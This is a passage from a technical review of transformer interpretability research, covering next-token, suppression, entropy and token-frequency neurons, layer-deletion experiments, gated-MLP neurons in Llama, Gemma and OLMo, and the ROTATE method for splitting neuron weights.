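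Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which a limited number of neurons represent the features of text. The most important features each have a neuron mostly to themselves, and the rest share. If the importance of the feature ranked r falls off as r^(−β), the number of features with their own neuron grows as x^(1/β), which matches the measured range of α when β is between about 1.4 and 2. The power law for importance is an assumption, but the model also makes a prediction that they could test, which is that features that already have their own neuron should become more cleanly separated from the others as language models grow.

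Vocabulary projections are consistent with this. In the Pythia, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families, the average excess kurtosis of the shared neurons rises with model size, while that of the remaining neurons stays near zero. The shared neurons therefore affect tokens more selectively in larger models.

Shared neurons, however, aren't concentrated in the same layers as prediction neurons. Dravid and colleagues found them at many depths. Their distribution across layers differed between model sizes, and in Pythia-6.9B they were most concentrated in the early layers. In GPT-2 Medium, the most common type of universal neuron responds to a particular current token and is found mostly in the first two layers, so a neuron being shared between models doesn't indicate that it predicts the next token.

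## The division of labour between middle and final layers

Prediction and suppression neurons are among several signs that a transformer's layers perform different functions at different depths. Lad and colleagues looked for other signs by deleting layers and by running them in the wrong order. They wanted to reconcile the view that every layer moves the prediction slightly closer to the right answer, with heavy overlap in what the layers do, with the view that particular components have specific functions. By June 2025, they had added five models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families to the original GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, for a total of 16 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters each.

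### Deleting and swapping layers

To delete a layer, Lad and colleagues set the outputs of its attention and MLP blocks to zero, so that the residual stream reached the next layer unchanged. To swap two neighbours, they ran layer 11, for example, before layer 10. They did this at every depth, without any retraining, and compared the altered model with the intact one on a million tokens from the Pile. One measure was how often both models had the same top prediction. Another was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

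KL = Σ p_t·log(p_t/q_t)

where p_t is the probability that the intact model gives to token t and q_t is the probability that the altered model gives to it. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it is large if the altered model gives little probability to tokens that the intact one favours.

The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy on the top prediction. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. A swap keeps both layers' contributions to the residual stream. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, swapping them changes the result only if the layers' outputs depend on each other. The small effect suggests that a middle layer depends only weakly on the output of the layer just before it.

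The first layer is an exception. Deleting or moving it ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability over a great many tokens. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, and that the later layers can't process the residual stream properly without it.

The last layer matters more in some models than in others. In some, swapping the last two layers did about as much damage as moving the first layer, while the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. The damaged models were presumably Pythia models, since the main comparison covers only GPT-2 and Pythia. The researchers didn't isolate the cause. They attribute the generally smoother changes across GPT-2 XL's layers to dropout in training and to its 48 layers, twice as many as in Pythia-1.4B, which has about the same number of parameters. The number of layers can't explain why GPT-2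 Small, which has only 12, also tolerated the swap.

A model can tolerate the loss of a layer even if it writes a lot to the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. If layer 11 normally cancels part of what layer 10 writes, then deleting layer 10 also leaves layer 11 without that output to cancel, and the net loss is smaller than layer 10's output would suggest. This cancelling is also one reason congruence is less reliable before the last layer.

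### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues also compared the outputs of different layers and found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar representations. Together with the deletion results, this led them to propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main observations |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention goes to nearby tokens, and the model fails without its first layer |
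| Feature engineering | Builds up representations of meaning | Word senses are easiest to read off in the middle layers, where the logit lens is still uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns meaning into candidates for the next token | Prediction neurons appear, and the logit lens approaches the final output |
| Residual sharpening | Removes what is no longer useful and settles the probabilities | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and MLP outputs grow |

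The first stage has the most direct evidence. A word like "refurbishments" takes up several tokens, so the model has to bring information from the earlier tokens to the last one before it can treat them as a word. In Pythia-2.8B, the researchers found an attention head in layer 2 that does this. At the last token of such a word, the head attends to the earlier tokens, most strongly to the first. It doesn't show this pattern on tokens that don't form a word.

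Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested this stage by activation patching. They traced it to a two-step process in layer 1 of Llama2-7B and found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families. The number of layers involved depends on how a model encodes token order. It is one to five in models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares, and five to ten in models that add a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. Even five layers would be more than 40% of the depth of a 12-layer network, so a stage doesn't occupy a fixed share of every model.

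For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's residual stream to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. It ranged only from roughly 52% to 64%, and guessing gets about 50%, so the position of the peak is more informative than its height.

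At the depth where these classifiers do best, the logit lens still gives very uncertain predictions. The entropy of these predictions and their KL divergence from the final output start to fall steadily around the middle of the network. (The paper at one point describes the divergence as low in the early and middle layers, but this must be a mistake, since a low divergence could hardly fall so far afterwards.) The researchers infer that the middle layers hold information about meaning that the model hasn't yet turned into a prediction.

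The divergence falls fastest where prediction neurons become more common, which Lad and colleagues take as a sign that these neurons do the conversion. The match is less convincing across model families. The divergence falls more steeply and smoothly in GPT-2 than in Pythia, although by the paper's figures GPT-2 has, if anything, a smaller share of prediction neurons. Something besides the number of these neurons must affect how fast the divergence falls.

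The two curves are also not independent evidence, because the logit lens and the vocabulary projection both miss predictions that aren't encoded in the output directions. If a model began predicting earlier but switched to those directions only halfway through, both methods would show prediction starting at the halfway point.

A less prominent result in the paper doesn't have this problem. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B, the researchers measured how an MLP block's output changes when its layer is moved one place earlier. In the first half of the network, the moved block's output resembled that of the block it displaced more than its own usual output. In the second half, its output stayed close to its usual output and was nearly orthogonal to its neighbours' outputs. Moving a layer doesn't change its neurons' output weights, so the difference must come from which neurons fire and how strongly.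 Late MLPs are evidently more specialised. Because the measurement doesn't use the vocabulary, it is good evidence for a real change around the middle of the network, though it doesn't show that the specialisation concerns next tokens.

The evidence for the fourth stage is more ambiguous. Lad and colleagues took blocks of five consecutive layers and ran each layer twice in a row (5, 5, 6, 6 and so on). Repeating layers from the second half of the model lowered the entropy of the output, and repeating those at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved results on standard benchmarks. But repeating a layer repeats everything it does, including any promotion of the leading token, which would also lower the entropy. The drop therefore can't be attributed specifically to the suppression neurons.

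The later NeurIPS version of the paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, softens this part of the theory. Its abstract renames the last stage "residual calibration" and presents the four stages as a hypothesis rather than a framework. The new name is better because sharpening only makes a model more confident. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, Joshi et al. (2025) found a phase in the upper layers of several open models that corrects confidence after the model has settled on an answer. They also found that a small change along one direction in the residual stream improves calibration without reducing accuracy. They conclude that calibration develops throughout the network, not only in its final step.

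Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) supports the last point. In the models it examines, early layers rank frequent tokens highest, and later layers replace many of these guesses with tokens that fit the context. Function words such as "the" settle early, while content words and recalled facts need more layers, so output preparation begins at different depths for different words.

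Language models also don't need these stages to work. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examines models that run the same block of layers several times. Those converted from ordinary transformers go through much the same stages as ordinary models, but another looped model, Huginn-0125, shows no recognisable stages. The developers of a third, Ouro 2.6B, trained a model with 24 layers and then duplicated them to get 48. Each half of the 48 goes through the full set of stages, so layers in the middle of the block behave like final layers. They apparently learned this behaviour when they were at the end of the network and kept much of it after the duplication put them in the middle.

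### Changing the confidence but not the ranking

The final layers seem to do more than pick tokens. Neuron 945 of layer 23, the entropy neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium, has large output weights but an almost flat vocabulary projection, whereas an important token-picking neuron would be expected to have a sharply peaked one. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training would probably have shrunk this neuron's weights if they were of no use.

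Stolfo and colleagues worked out how entropy neurons act. Lengthening a vector in the residual stream usually changes some logits, but the size of the change depends on the vector's direction. Singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix ranks the directions by the size of this effect. GPT-2 Small has 768 of them, and the effect drops to nearly zero from about the 755th onwards. A neuron can therefore write a long vector in about a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on the logits. The researchers call these directions an effective null space of the unembedding, and all six of the entropy neurons they selected write almost exclusively into it.

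Such a vector still affects the output because it contributes to the LayerNorm scale s. Suppose the entries of the stream have a variance of 9, so s is 3. If an entropy neuron adds an uncorrelated vector with a variance of 16, the variance rises to 25 and s rises to 5. All the gaps between logits that come from the original stream then shrink to three fifths of their size.

A neuron can also make the model more confident by lowering s, which happens when it writes the opposite of a component that the residual stream already has in the null space.

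To find these neurons in other models, Stolfo and colleagues computed the share of each neuron's output weights that lies in the null space:

ρ = |part of w in the null space| / |w|

In the last layers of GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest fraction of their effect passing through the LayerNorm. If removing a neuron changes the prediction error by 0.10 when s can change and by 0.02 when s is held fixed, that fraction is 80%. The results were broadly the same in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B. Entropy neurons therefore occur outside GPT-2 and in models without tied embeddings, such as Pythia.

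On ordinary text, neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small prevents very large errors when the model is confident and wrong, but makes predictions slightly worse when the model is right. In one passage, the model assigns a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", but the text continues differently. The neuron fires there and reduces the error.

A model can also easily become too confident on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100 sequences, each made of 100 tokens of web text followed by an exact copy. On the copy, the model's predictions were much more accurate and more certain, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. The researchers then prevented neuron 2378's activation from rising above its average on the first occurrence of the text. The entropy of the output fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from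 becoming far more certain.

The signal for this comes from induction heads in earlier layers, which continue repeated passages. When the researchers forced one of them, head 1 of layer 5, to attend only to the first token of the text, the activation of neuron 2378 dropped considerably. When they also disabled two more induction heads, the activation fell close to its level on text that doesn't repeat. So the same heads in the middle of the network help make the prediction and activate a neuron at the end that moderates it.

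### Common and rare tokens

In the last layer of Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues found another kind of neuron that adjusts confidence. These neurons, which they call token-frequency neurons, change the logits directly. A model with no information about the context predicts best by giving each token a probability proportional to how common it is. The researchers counted the tokens in the Pile, Pythia's training data, and found that the model's output gets closer to these frequencies when its entropy is higher.

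If f_t is the frequency of token t, the frequency direction assigns to each token the score

v_t = log f_t − average of log f over the vocabulary

A neuron that adds c·v_t to each logit multiplies the odds of token A over token B by (f_A/f_B)^c, where f is a token's frequency. With c = −0.1, those odds halve if A is a thousand times as common as B, and fall by about a fifth if A is only ten times as common. Unlike a next-token neuron, such a neuron affects the entire vocabulary, by amounts that vary with token frequency.

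The researchers identified these neurons with the same averaging test they used for entropy neurons, but held the logits' component along the frequency direction constant instead of s. For some neurons, this removed much of the effect. The researchers found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B.

A neuron's top tokens can be misleading about its effect on the output. Neuron 417 of layer 23 in Pythia-410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones, yet this moves the output towards the true token frequencies, because the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants. Lowering the logits of common tokens also makes the model less certain.

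Some of the upper-layer neurons that Geva and colleagues saw promoting rare tokens may be token-frequency neurons. Neuron 3354 of GPT-2 Large, whose top tokens are odd ones, may be one too. The top 30 tokens aren't enough to tell, but comparing each neuron's full vocabulary projection with token frequencies could settle it.

### The routing claim for GPT-2 Small

Peter Balogh makes a more ambitious claim about the last layer of GPT-2 Small in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026). He singles out seven "consensus" neurons and one further neuron, number 2123, which tends to fire when few of the seven do. The pattern is very clear on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text:

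| Consensus neurons active | Share of all tokens | How often neuron 2123 fires | Average length of the MLP's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 |
| 2 of 7 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 |
| 4 of 7 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 |
| 6 of 7 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 |

*Darkness Visible* (2026) interprets the pattern as a routing program. On this account, the seven neurons each detect a different aspect of normal language, and neuron 2123 indicates an exception. The MLP then either changes the prediction or leaves it mostly unchanged. The paper assigns readable roles to 27 neurons, leaves about 3,040 others unexplained, and reports that this organisation appears only in the last layer.

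The correlation is strong, but "routing" is a doubtful name for it because neurons in the same layer can't switch one another on or off. If neuron 2123 and the rest of the layer change together, they must be responding to the same thing in the residual stream.

Neuron 2123 is also one of the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied, which have unusually large output weights. Whenever it fires strongly, it adds a long vector to the MLP's output, which may explain part of the relation in the last column. An entropy neuron that fires on unusual text would produce a similar table even if processing were not divided into two paths. One could test this by subtracting the neuron's own contribution and checking whether the rest of the output still grows.

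There appears to be no independent replication. Balogh looked at GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, but only at neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Neurons have no natural order, so neuron 2123 in one model has no special relation to neuron 2123 in another. In GPT-2 Medium, he also tested layer 11, which is in the middle of the model's 24 layers. His failure to find the pattern is therefore very weak evidence that larger models lack it, and he leaves a proper search to future work.

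### Planned words and output words

The evidence so far supports a rough order in which the model processes meaning before output and adjusts its confidence near the end. Tracing individual predictions tests this order more strictly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced predictions in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its MLP blocks with transcoders, auxiliary networks of the kind Hanna and Ameisen later used on Qwen-3, and drew attribution graphs, which show how strongly each transcoder unit contributes to other units and to the output.

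One example fits the simple order well. The model has to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Units for Texas and units that favour names of capitals in general become active. Together they activate units that favour "Austin", which raise its logit. But the graph also has a more direct connection from "Dallas" to the "Austin" units, so part of the effect on the answer bypasses the intermediate step.

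Their example of a rhyming couplet is harder to reconcile with it. The first line ends in "grab it", and the model completes the second with "rabbit". Units for "rabbit" are already active at the line break, before the model writes the second line. When the researchers suppressed them there, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". A unit tied to an output word can therefore represent a word several tokens ahead and influence the words that lead up to it, rather than prepare the next token.

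A unit's depth in these graphs is also not directly comparable with a neuron's depth. Each unit in the transcoder for Claude reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the outputs of all later MLPs. A unit early in a graph may thus stand for a chain of neurons, the last of which acts on the logits from a much later layer. The researchers say the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

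The choice of "an" before "accountant" in Qwen-3 shows why depth alone can't separate meaning from output. While the model is choosing the article, the units for "accountant" mostly serve as information about what comes later. One position later, "accountant" is the word to predict. Kim and Lee's decoding of the coming noun showed that late layers also contain information about a word beyond the next one. But the last layer's additions can affect later positions only through the token the model chooses, because no attention block follows them.

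## Token-aligned neurons in Llama, Gemma and OLMo

Most of the detailed evidence on next-token neurons comes from GPT-2 and Pythia, where a neuron's activation can be strongly positive but never strongly negative. Llama, Gemma and OLMo use gated MLPs, which allow strongly negative activations too. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes SwiGLU, the most popular type of gated MLP, as standard in open models, citing Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

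### One neuron, two signs

Leaving out biases, a gated MLP computes

MLP(x) = W_out·(σ(W_gate·x) ⊙ (W_in·x))

Each neuron now has two sets of input weights, the gate weights w_gate and the linear input weights w_in. Its activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream:

a = σ(w_gate·x) · (w_in·x)

In SwiGLU, σ is the Swish function, which multiplies a number z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Gemma uses GELU, as GPT-2 does. The two functions have similar shapes, and with either one, a strongly negative gate reading nearly switches the neuron off. The linear reading has no such limit, and a negative one makes the activation negative.

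Suppose a neuron has a congruence of 0.5 with "when", and its gate reading is 3 on two texts. Swish turns 3 into 2.86.

| Text | Linear reading | Activation | Change in the logit of "when" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.86 × 2 = 5.7 | +2.9 |
| B | −2 | 2.86 × (−2) = −5.7 | −2.9 |

The same output weights multiply the odds of "when" relative to an unaffected token by about 17 on text A and divide them by about 17 on text B.

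In a gated model, reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves a neuron's output unchanged because the two minus signs cancel, so the sign of a congruence score has no meaning by itself. A search for next-token neurons that keeps only each neuron's highest positive score, as Neo and colleagues did for GPT-2 Large, can miss neurons that promote their token by activating negatively. Sebastian Gerstner and Hinrich Schütze describe one such neuron, neuron 10972 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B, in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Its output weights point away from "when", but its strongest activations are negative, so it promotes "when".

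The labels "prediction neuron" and "suppression neuron" have the same problem, since in GPT-2 they depend on the sign of the skew. Gerstner and Schütze guessed each neuron's usual sign from the angle between its two sets of input weights. If these point in similar directions, both readings tend to be positive together. They don't put much trust in this rule, and one of their examples shows why. They selected neuron 4180 of layer 29 as a clear suppression neuron, but its strongest activation, on the text "here or", is positive and raises the score of "there", the actual next word. The neuron's two sets of input weights are almost at right angles, so the angle gives almost no indication of its usual sign.

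By this rule, OLMo-7B has 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons. The total, 0.5% of the model's 352,256 neurons, is more reliable than the split between the two types. This share isn't comparable with the figures for GPT-2 because the researchers required an excess kurtosis of about 231.

### What neurons read and what they write

Gerstner and Schütze mainly studied how a neuron's output weights relate to its input weights. They calculated the cosine similarities between the three weight vectors of every neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with up to 9 billion parameters. If the cosine between a neuron's output weights and its linear input weights is above 0.5, the neuron strengthens what it detects, which they call enrichment. If the cosine is below −0.5, the neuron writes the opposite of what it detects, which they call depletion.

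Often the gate weights point in a third direction, which makes the effect conditional. For example, a neuron might strengthen an existing prediction of "review" only when the gate detects that a verb comes next.

In all 12 models, the median cosine between linear input and output weights is positive in the early layers and negative in the final layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. Depletion neurons are more common in the last few layers but are still a minority there. In GPT-2, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues' data show what would count as depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers, so input-output relations in GPT-2 are a poor guide to those in gated models.

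The counts for OLMo-7B also show how prediction neurons fit into this scheme:

| Output weights | Share of all neurons | Share of prediction neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the linear input weights (enrichment) | 35% | 6% |
| Opposite to the linear input weights (depletion) | 4% | 21% |
| Aligned with the gate weights only | 7% | 10% |
| Aligned with neither | 55% | 63% |

The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large partly amplifies a push towards " an" already in the residual stream. Strong amplification of this kind seems unusual among OLMo-7B's prediction neurons, most of which write a direction they don't clearly read. Depth explains some of the difference between the columns, because enrichment neurons are common in earlier layers and prediction neurons in later ones. The 0.5 threshold also excludes weaker amplification.

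A neuron can predict a token by depletion, that is, by removing evidence against that token from the residual stream. For example, neuron 10900 of layer 29 promotes "these". Both its input weight vectors detect a stream that points away from "these" and towards words like "today" and "nowadays". In such contexts, "these days" is a plausible continuation that the model has so far given too little weight.

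Another depletion neuron, number 9634 of layer 31, suppresses "again" in some contexts and promotes it in others. Its strongest positive activations, which suppress "again", are often on punctuation before words such as "meanwhile". On the token "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate reading is slightly negative. Swish returns a small negative number for such readings (at lowest −0.28), which reverses the neuron's effect, so it weakly promotes "again". Gerstner and Schütze chose these examples from neurons with very high kurtosis in the last layers, and they haven't tested their interpretations by ablation.

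*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) also finds that the small negative values matter. Clamping only the negative inputs to the activation function in a selected 1% of each layer's neurons made Llama 3.1 8B worse at grammar. Doing the same to random neurons affected its predictions much less.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found that this reversal is the normal state of most neurons. Across ten gated models, between 62% and 83% of gate readings at a given token are negative. A neuron that strengthens a direction when its gate is open subtracts a little of the same direction when its gate is closed. Summed over thousands of neurons, these small subtractions help the next gated MLP cancel, on average, 15% to 46% of a direction's size in the residual stream, although the MLP amplifies between a fifth and a third of directions.

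This offers a simpler explanation for Patrawala and colleagues' finding that adjacent layers counteract each other, which they interpreted as later layers rejecting unsuitable features. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested their explanation by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its activation function. The average cosine between adjacent layers' outputs rose from −0.18 to +0.02, but only to −0.17 after the same training with the normal function.

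The next layer may well therefore weaken a middle-layer neuron's push towards a token, even when that token is correct. The main measurements cover roughly the layers from one eighth to five eighths of the way through each model, so they don't show how large this effect is near the end.

### Clamping a "dog" neuron in Llama 3.1

Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, tested whether changing a single token-aligned neuron can control the output of a gated model. He searched Llama 3.1 8B for neurons connected with "dog" and "California" by projecting the neurons' linear input weights, rather than their output weights, onto the vocabulary. His lists therefore show what a neuron responds to, but not whether it also promotes those tokens.

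For each of the model's 458,752 neurons, Davies turned the projection into probabilities with softmax and divided the probability of the chosen word by the average probability of the neuron's top 100 tokens. A neuron that put all its probability on the chosen word would score 100. The search took less than eight seconds on one graphics card. Neuron 1442 of layer 26 stood out for "dog", and its top tokens also included "puppy" and words for dog in other languages. Neuron 313 of layer 32, the last layer because Davies numbers them from 1, stood out for "California", along with tokens for Sacramento and LA.

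He then clamped each neuron (held its value fixed whatever the text) at levels from −500 to 500. After "My favourite animal is", strongly negative values of the "dog" neuron reduced the probability of "dog" to zero, and strongly positive values raised it above 90%. He also clamped the neuron at 145 in the Instruct version, which Meta trained to answer questions. When he asked for its favourite animal, the unmodified model's answers included elephants, cats and sloths as well as dogs. With the neuron clamped, every answer named dogs as the favourite, and some mentioned canines or a terrier, so the neuron seems to affect a topic more than a single next token.

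For the "California" neuron, by contrast, a strongly negative value raised the probability of "California" after "I live in" to nearly 1. Davies calls this curious and doesn't explain it, but the gated formula is consistent with two explanations. The neuron's output weights may point away from "California", as they would in a depletion neuron. Or the clamp may fix only the linear reading, which the gate then multiplies. A gate value of −0.2 would turn a clamp of −500 into an activation of +100, which promotes "California" if the output weights point towards it. Computing the neuron's congruence with "California" and recording the gate value on this prompt would show which explanation is correct.

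The experiment shows that these neurons can influence the output, but it is weak evidence of what they normally do. A value of 500 is probably far outside the usual range. For comparison, the strongest activation among Gerstner and Schütze's six example neurons in OLMo-7B was below 19 on 20 million tokens. Davies also doesn't report clamping random neurons, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to the neurons he selected.

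One analysis found that 75.4% of neurons kept the same top token after the model was trained as an assistant. Some of these neurons may have no clear meaning, because even a neuron with an arbitrary top token may keep it if training changes its weights only slightly.

Davies also acknowledges that the method handles only concepts that fit in one token, that he tried it on only one size of model, and that it works less well for less common topics. A search for "Dumbledore" found a general "wizard" neuron, and clamping it made the model talk about wizards but never about Dumbledore. Sherlock Holmes did have his own dominant neuron. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, adds that a vocabulary projection only approximates the information that the final layer could linearly decode.

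### Splitting a neuron's weights with ROTATE

A single list of tokens also helps little when a neuron combines unrelated concepts. ROTATE (Avrahamy et al., 2026) is a method for splitting such a neuron's weights into parts with one concept each, called vocabulary channels. It uses only the weights and searches for directions close to the neuron's own whose projections onto the vocabulary have high kurtosis.

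They chose kurtosis because they found that known concept neurons have unusually high values. A neuron with low kurtosis may therefore be a mixture of several high-kurtosis directions.

Let w be one of a neuron's weight vectors. ROTATE turns it into a new vector v of the same length,

v = w·(I − 2hhᵀ/|h|²)

where I is the identity matrix and h is a vector that the method learns by gradient descent. It adjusts h to make the following loss as small as possible:

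loss = −λ·log(1 + excess kurtosis of v's vocabulary projection) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The kurtosis term favours a v that affects a few tokens strongly. The cosine term penalises moving away from w. Without it, the method could return any direction with high kurtosis, even one unrelated to the neuron. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose w = (3, 4), where the first axis stands for words about time and the second for words about negation. With h = (3, −1), the formula gives v = (0, 5), which lies entirely along the negation axis. Its cosine with w is 0.8, so the second part of the loss rises by 0.2. If the excess kurtosis rises from 9 to 99 and λ is 0.3, the first part falls by about 0.69, so the total loss decreases.

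(Strictly speaking, the formula describes a reflection, not a rotation. The researchers also tried combining two reflections, which gives a true rotation, and got practically the same results.)

Running the method again from a new starting point would usually lead back to negation. ROTATE therefore masks the tokens with extreme scores by setting those scores to zero in all later runs. With the negation words masked, the time direction (5, 0) becomes the better solution, even though its cosine with w is only 0.6. In a test on 50 neurons, 20 runs with masking accounted for 78% of the length of the weight vectors, compared with 19% without it. The researchers used 50 runs per vector in their main experiments. They also masked known glitch tokens from the start, because these rarely trained tokens have extreme vectors and the search kept returning to them.

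To check whether the channels describe real behaviour, they split the gate weights of 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. They tested the channels on sentences written by a language model, as with Gemma's neuron 9005. A channel counted as faithful if the sentences meant to match it activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the other sentences did.

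For comparison, the researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that represent the residual stream as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They selected the features most similar to each neuron's weights and tested these in the same way:

| Model and layer | ROTATE | Better of two SAE versions | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
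| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

ROTATE did better in every case, but more than half of the Gemma channels still failed. SAEs are also an imperfect comparison, because they are trained to reconstruct the residual stream rather than to split up neurons.

ROTATE's descriptions were most useful for moderate activations, which descriptions based on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly tend to miss. A language model compared ROTATE's descriptions with those from a strong activation-based method on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, and judged that ROTATE's better explained why the neuron fired in 63% to 69% of comparisons.

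The researchers also tested causation by removing a channel from the gate weights. The neuron's activation fell close to zero on the texts assigned to that channel and barely changed on others. This result partly follows from how they assigned the texts. They matched each text to the channel that best fit the residual stream, so removing that channel was bound to remove much of the gate reading.

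### What splitting the output weights can show

The output weights need a different test because a neuron that fires adds its whole output vector to the residual stream, so every output channel is active at once. Avrahamy and colleagues gave the model a prompt that repeats a few words, such as "cat" after "cat", then replaced the next token's vector with the neuron's output weights. The model tends to continue with words that reflect the inserted vector. The researchers counted how many of the generated tokens were among a channel's top 50 tokens, then removed that channel from the output weights and counted again.

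Removing a channel from a neuron reduced the share of that channel's tokens in the output by 87% to 90% on average. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised their share by 14% to 24%, though the effect varied greatly between cases. In one neuron, removing the channel for tokens such as "wasn't" and "didn't" reduced their share of the output from about 18% to 2%.

This is good evidence that the channels carry separable information, but not that the neuron promotes those tokens on ordinary text. The researchers inserted the vector at the start of the network, so it passed through every layer, and enlarged it up to 400 times to match the length of a normal token vector. In normal use, the vector is much smaller and enters the residual stream at the neuron's own layer.

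Splitting the output weights also doesn't change the neuron's direct effect on the logits. Neuron 6528 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it has output channels that promote words for parents and suppress words for riding and for mechanical things. A positive activation has all three effects at once, whatever caused the neuron to fire. Some other component has to determine which of the promoted tokens the model predicts, as with a neuron that promotes all the months. A neuron like this can therefore help predict any of those tokens without being a next-token neuron in the strict sense.

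A gated neuron can, however, promote different tokens depending on the sign of its activation. Neuron 9005 in the same layer fires positively on code with comparison operators and promotes words such as "negative" and "positive". On phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", it fires negatively and promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait". The two groups of tokens align with opposite directions of one output vector, so the neuron doesn't promote both at once. Such neurons are easier to find by kurtosis than by skew, which can be close to zero when both ends of a projection have extreme scores.

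For the gate (input) weights of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens ranked outside the top 200 in the original projection, with a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens that an ordinary projection never would, but the median is also close to what randomly chosen tokens would have. If output channels behave similarly, the neuron as a whole has only average congruence with many of their tokens and does not particularly promote them directly. Later layers might still respond to the channel, but the original projection is the better guide for finding next-token neurons.

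### Kurtosis during training and in the middle layers

Avrahamy and colleagues also tracked the kurtosis of output weights as OLMo-2-7B trained on 4 trillion tokens. In the untrained model, the median excess kurtosis was close to zero in every layer, as expected from random weights. It rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, so neurons acquire their alignment with tokens through training, mostly in this early phase. The values were highest around layers 15 to 20 of 32 and in the final layers.

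The peak in the middle differs from the pattern in GPT-2 Medium, where prediction neurons start to become common about halfway through and are most frequent near the end. But the two studies measured different things. The OLMo-2 figures are medians, which describe a typical neuron, while prediction neurons are rare. For example, if every neuron in one layer has an excess kurtosis of 2, while in another layer 10% of neurons have 300 and the rest have 0.5, the first layer has the higher median even though all the prediction neurons are in the second.

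This explanation fits the older OLMo-7B, where the neurons that passed Gerstner and Schütze's very high threshold were mostly in the final layers. A model could therefore have moderately token-aligned neurons throughout its middle layers and the most strongly aligned ones in its final layers.

The choice of measure may also contribute to the middle peak in OLMo-2. Avrahamy and colleagues use dot products rather than the cosine similarities Gurnee and colleagues used, so tokens with unusually long unembedding vectors can raise a neuron's kurtosis. Repeating the OLMo-2 measurement with cosines would show whether the peak remains.

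The faithfulness tests provide only limited support for the peak in the middle layers. In Llama, ROTATE's score rises from about 0.50 in layers 4 and 8 to 0.71 in layer 18, then falls to 0.58 in layer 22. In Gemma, it stays between 0.43 and 0.47 in all five layers tested, from layer 2 to layer 24. These scores are for gate weights, so they measure how well tokens describe what a neuron reads, not what it writes.

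High kurtosis in a middle layer also does not mean that the favoured tokens come next when the neuron fires. Repeating Geva and colleagues' 2020 agreement test in layers 15 to 20 of OLMo-2-7B would show how many of these neurons predict the next token. For negative activations, the test would use the tokens at the bottom of the projection.

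## Why these neurons are found in the late layers

The middle-layer peak in OLMo-2 is unusual. Most searches have found token-aligned neurons mainly in the second half of the network, with the strongest ones near the end. This may be partly because late neurons have fewer ways to affect the output and more information about the context. But the pattern could also come from how the neurons are measured. The measurements may miss early neurons that represent tokens by different directions, overrate late neurons whose output weight vectors are longer, or fail to distinguish the current input token from the predicted next token.

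### What a late neuron can still affect

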